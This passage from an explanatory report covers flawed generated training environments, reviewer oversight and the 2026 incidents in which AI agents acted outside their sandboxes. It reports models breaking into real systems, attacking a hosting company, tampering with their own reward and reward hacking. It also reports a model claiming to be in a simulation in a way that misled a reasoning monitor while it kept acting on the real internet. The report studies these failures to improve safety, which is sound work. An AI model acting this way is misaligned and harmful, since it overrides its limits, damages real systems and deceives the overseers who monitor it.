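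Sheth and colleagues suggest layered oversight, in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable or more expensive reviewers. This helps, but most flags can still be false alarms when flaws are rare. Suppose a monitor screens a million environments, of which 1,000 are flawed. If it catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it produces about 20,900 flags, of which only 900 are correct. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a correct flag too.

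Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes something similar in real training. By spring 2026, the company was making environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

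If 10% of environments are flawed, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one flaw. A spot check will therefore usually show that the collection has a problem, but someone still has to find and repair the remaining flaws. Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could return to training.

### The incidents of 2026

Reviewing environments doesn't help if an agent can act outside them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which agents acted outside their environments or took other unwanted actions. The table lists where these cases arose and includes a problem from a training run.

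| Case | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four Anthropic incidents | Evaluation | A configuration error left internet access open, and models broke into real systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Evaluation | Models escaped a sealed test environment and attacked a company that hosts AI models |
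| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Training | The model learned to write notes to a reviewer who didn't exist |

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model in the British test did not escape its sandbox and that the institute found no resulting harm. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to its long-running model, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

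The Mythos Preview case shows how a generated environment can teach a model a habit that carries over to other tasks. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, and the model began to address "the reviewer" in tasks that had none. It also added many disclaimers to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing.

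The four Anthropic incidents came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that it searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe. A program first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Automated review can cover far more transcripts than people can read, but it can only find incidents in the transcripts included in the search. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out some evaluations that also had internet access.

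### Why developers paused training

Both companies paused some training, although the incidents that prompted this occurred in evaluations. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a monitor that can detect escape attempts. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in August while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

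Part of the reason was that a training environment can have the same security holes as a test. Anthropic also suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model did not misbehave as much before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

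The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is strong evidence that a high concentration of faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much harm a few faulty environments do in a large and mostly sound collection. In the later assessment, Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's misreading of evidence that it was on the real internet. Such biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access for an independent review.

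In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a training run would have to cover the period before deployment, when the agent is still changing. If the environments change too, the case would have to set limits on what any environment can reach, rather than rely on a list of approved environments. It would also have to state how much of the curriculum reviewers will check and which findings would stop the run.

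### Generated environments as safety tests

Generated environments also let people study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Suppose a driving hazard occurs once in a million kilometres. A car would have to travel about 100 million kilometres to meet it 100 times, while a simulator can start every episode a few seconds before the hazard occurs. Waymo's world model for driving (2026) is one example.

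The teachers described earlier can also search for an agent's weaknesses before release. Researchers stop training the agent and have the teacher look for levels with high regret. A robot that succeeds on 99% of random floor plans may fail whenever a doorway follows a sharp turn, and a directed search can find this failure much sooner than random tests can. The failures it finds don't show how often the robot will fail in use, because the search deliberately collects bad cases. If the search finds no failures, that is evidence only about the levels its generator can produce.

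Anthropic used simulations in this way after its incidents. In one set of tests, a language model simulated all the software, so no attack could reach a real system. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the original incidents, and reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour.

These tests came after the failures. Before release, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It had the technology to build one but had not thought of it. A generator can easily vary the details of a scenario, but its designers still have to include the kind of scenario that matters.

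Simulator error also limits these tests. If a simulated tyre grips ice better than a real one, a car can pass every test and still skid on the road. The opposite error would lead engineers to correct a weakness the car doesn't have. Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from such differences between simulation and reality. The differences are especially hard to measure for rare hazards, because there are few real recordings to compare with.

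### Agents that recognise a test

A safety test is also misleading if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran it with three models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated.

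The models were right about that, which makes the 30% hard to interpret. Perhaps they would behave well in a real system and saw no harm in attacking a fake one. Or they might wrongly conclude that a real system is fake and attack it too. The figures measure harmful actions, not how often a model recognises a test, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The original incident shows that the second possibility is realistic. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it acted on the real internet. When researchers replayed the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence without the history were much more likely to judge them real. The original model's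 claims that it was in a simulation may therefore have served partly to justify continuing the task.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled in the same way. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. That type of monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on. Reviewers therefore need to judge an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons.

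Generated curricula could plausibly make this problem worse. An agent that trains only in simulated environments is right whenever it assumes that nothing is real, so training gives it no reason to check. None of its levels distinguishes "avoid harm" from "avoid harm unless this is a simulation". Anthropic's finding that biased reasoning didn't increase during training is some evidence against this explanation for its models, but it doesn't settle the question for other curricula.

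More realistic tests would make it harder for an agent to recognize that it is being tested, though it may still notice details that its testers overlooked. Developers can also give rules that apply whether or not the agent believes its surroundings are real. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the agent finds an open connection, whereas the claim that it has no access would be false.
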